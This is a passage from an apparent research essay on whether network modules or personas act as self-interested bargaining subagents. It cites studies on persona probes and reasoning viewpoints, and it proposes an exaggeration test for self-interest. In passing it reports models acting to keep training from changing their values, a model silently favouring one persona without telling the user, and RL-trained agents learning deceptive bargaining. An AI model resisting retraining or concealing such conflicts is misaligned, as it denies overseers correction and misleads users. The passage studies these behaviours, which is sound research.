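Visible disagreement inside a model isn't necessarily wasteful, either. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, with 90% of the reward for correct answers and 10% for the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Its written reasoning also included more questions and answers and more clashes between viewpoints as training went on, although neither earned any reward. Changes of viewpoint became more common until about step 160, then became less common as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

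This is what the planner view predicts. The model kept disagreement that went with better answers and dropped some of the switching when it was no longer needed. When Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in another model, conflicts between viewpoints increased and accuracy on the puzzles doubled from 27.1% to 54.8%. Attempts to reconcile the viewpoints barely increased during training, which fits the planner view less well. The researchers took this as a sign that the approaches compete and don't combine. But another language model identified these viewpoints in the text, and all of them served the same reward. The study doesn't show that any of them had a goal of its own.

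### What training doesn't reach

The planner's reply depends on the training examples. Suppose every object in training is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. A buyer module that exaggerates enough to force every trade through then makes no mistakes, and the network earns the best possible average gain, 1/3. A module that aims to complete trades would have the same loss as one that aims to maximize the total gain, because the two goals never conflict on these examples. If the network sees the full range of values and costs at run time, trading every time earns nothing on average, while trading only when the value *v* exceeds the cost *c* earns 1/6.

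Conflicts that are rare in training are almost as hard to correct as conflicts that never occur there. If a conflict arises in one example out of 10,000 and adds 0.2 to the loss on that example, it raises the average loss by only 0.00002, and a batch of 100 examples has about a 1% chance of including one. *Fruit of Preterition* calls this kind of limit a noise floor. Selection can't tune anything whose effect is too small to stand out from chance, so it aligns subagents with the whole only imperfectly.

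New situations can also create conflicts that were absent from training. For example, a buyer module might learn to inflate the value it reports whenever a certain signal shows that the seller module is hesitating. In training, this might always have corrected for excessive caution. If the signal means something else after deployment, the inflated reports cause bad trades, and no training update follows to correct them.

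Learning can also continue after deployment. A developer may keep training one module on its own results, which splits the credit again. Some networks also adapt while their parameters stay fixed, as Gibson and colleagues' transformers did when they inferred which process had produced a sequence. A module with that ability could learn at run time that exaggeration gets results, and training would have discouraged this only if the training examples included similar opportunities. A part might also influence its own training, since *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites tests in which whole models acted to keep training from changing their values.

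### Competing personas in language models

Language models can adopt personas, characters with their own manner and apparent preferences, and these are the most promising place to look for subagents. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues asked whether each persona has separate machinery for its preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between two tasks at a time and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, to predict those utilities.

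The researchers trained the probe only on the model's default assistant persona. When the model played an evil persona, whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146), the probe's predictions still correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (+0.243). The researchers also pushed the model's activity along the probe's direction for one task and against it for the other. Averaged over six personas, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. Opposed personas in this model therefore share some of the machinery that represents what is preferable.

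The result makes separate, self-contained subagents less likely, at least in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences underneath all the personas. But in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, pushing the model's activity in the same way had no comparable effect, and a probe trained on the default assistant predicted almost nothing about a sadistic persona added by further training. Larger models may keep their personas more separate. The prompts also brought out only one persona at a time, so these experiments don't show whether two personas active together would negotiate.

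Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, tracked eight personas, such as a planner and a verifier, while four models reasoned through questions. The strength of each persona at each stage helped predict whether the final answer would be right, but randomly chosen directions in the models' activity predicted it about as well. The eight personas overlapped so heavily that they amounted to two to four independent directions. Strengthening particular personas at particular stages improved accuracy slightly in three models and cut it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. The researchers say their term "polylogue" doesn't imply separate agents or voices inside the model.

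A conflict can also be invisible in the answer. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gives models two opposing personas with equal authority and describes how a model may recognize the conflict and favour one persona without telling the user about the conflict. Detecting bargaining therefore requires examining what passes between parts as well as the final output.

The clearest recent evidence of strategic deception comes from separate models. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models played a buyer and a seller with private information. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own bargaining payoff produced deceptive behaviour in several training set-ups. This agrees with the results for modules trained on separate profits. None of these studies shows two parts of one network bargaining with each other.

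### The exaggeration test

An experimenter can apply Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent to a single part by changing how much the part gains from exaggerating. The part will change its message if it is bargaining, but not if it is following a trained rule.

To test the buyer module, a researcher would freeze all parameters, fix its value at 0.6 and leave the seller module's asks spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. The researcher would change only the price of a completed sale and let the module observe the new arrangement. A sale would still happen whenever the bid is at least the ask. The table shows what three kinds of module would bid.

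| Price of a completed sale | Module that pursues its own profit | Module with a rule from halfway pricing | Module that pursues the total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer's bid | 0.425 | 0.483 | 0.650 |
| Halfway between bid and ask | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.650 |
| The seller's ask | 0.600 | 0.483 | 0.650 |

If the buyer pays its own bid, a lower bid saves more money, so a self-interested module lowers its bid further. If the buyer pays the ask, the bid no longer affects the price, and the module does best by bidding its true value. The rule-following module bids the same number under every payment rule. So does the module that pursues the total gain, because the price only moves profit from one module to the other. This module's bid of 0.65 is above its true value because the seller module inflates its asks, and a bid of 0.65 accepts exactly the trades worth making. The evidence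 of self-interest is therefore a change in the message when only the part's own payoff has changed, and exaggeration alone is not enough.

The payoff can also vary by degrees. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) varies it this way for whole language models, using a standard economic model in which an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and reports on it to someone who then chooses an action. The adviser wants the action to be slightly higher than the number warrants, and the size of that difference is the bias. With no bias, the adviser can report the exact number. At a bias of 0.01, the most informative credible report gives only which of seven ranges contains the number. The number of ranges falls to four at 0.04 and to two at 0.12, where the ranges are below and above 0.26. A part that bargains should likewise become vaguer or more extreme as its reason to mislead grows.

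A module may fail to react to a new price rule only because it never detected the rule, so the researcher has to check that this information reaches it. The test can also wrongly suggest that a module has a goal. If training included all three price rules, the module may have memorized a bid for each, and the test should then use a payoff that was not in training. Kenton and colleagues also suggest, as a control, cutting the link between an action and its consequences. If the module's bid still changes with the announced price rule when it no longer affects the sale or the price, the module is reacting to the announcement and not to what it could gain.

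*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference, including the boundary between the system and its surroundings. A buyer module might count as an agent if the researcher treats the memory it reads as part of it, but not if the memory is part of the environment. Retraining also affects where to draw the boundary. If the bid stays at 0.483 while the parameters are frozen and changes only after training resumes under the new price rule, the adaptation came from the training process, and the researcher should look again at the loss used to train the module.
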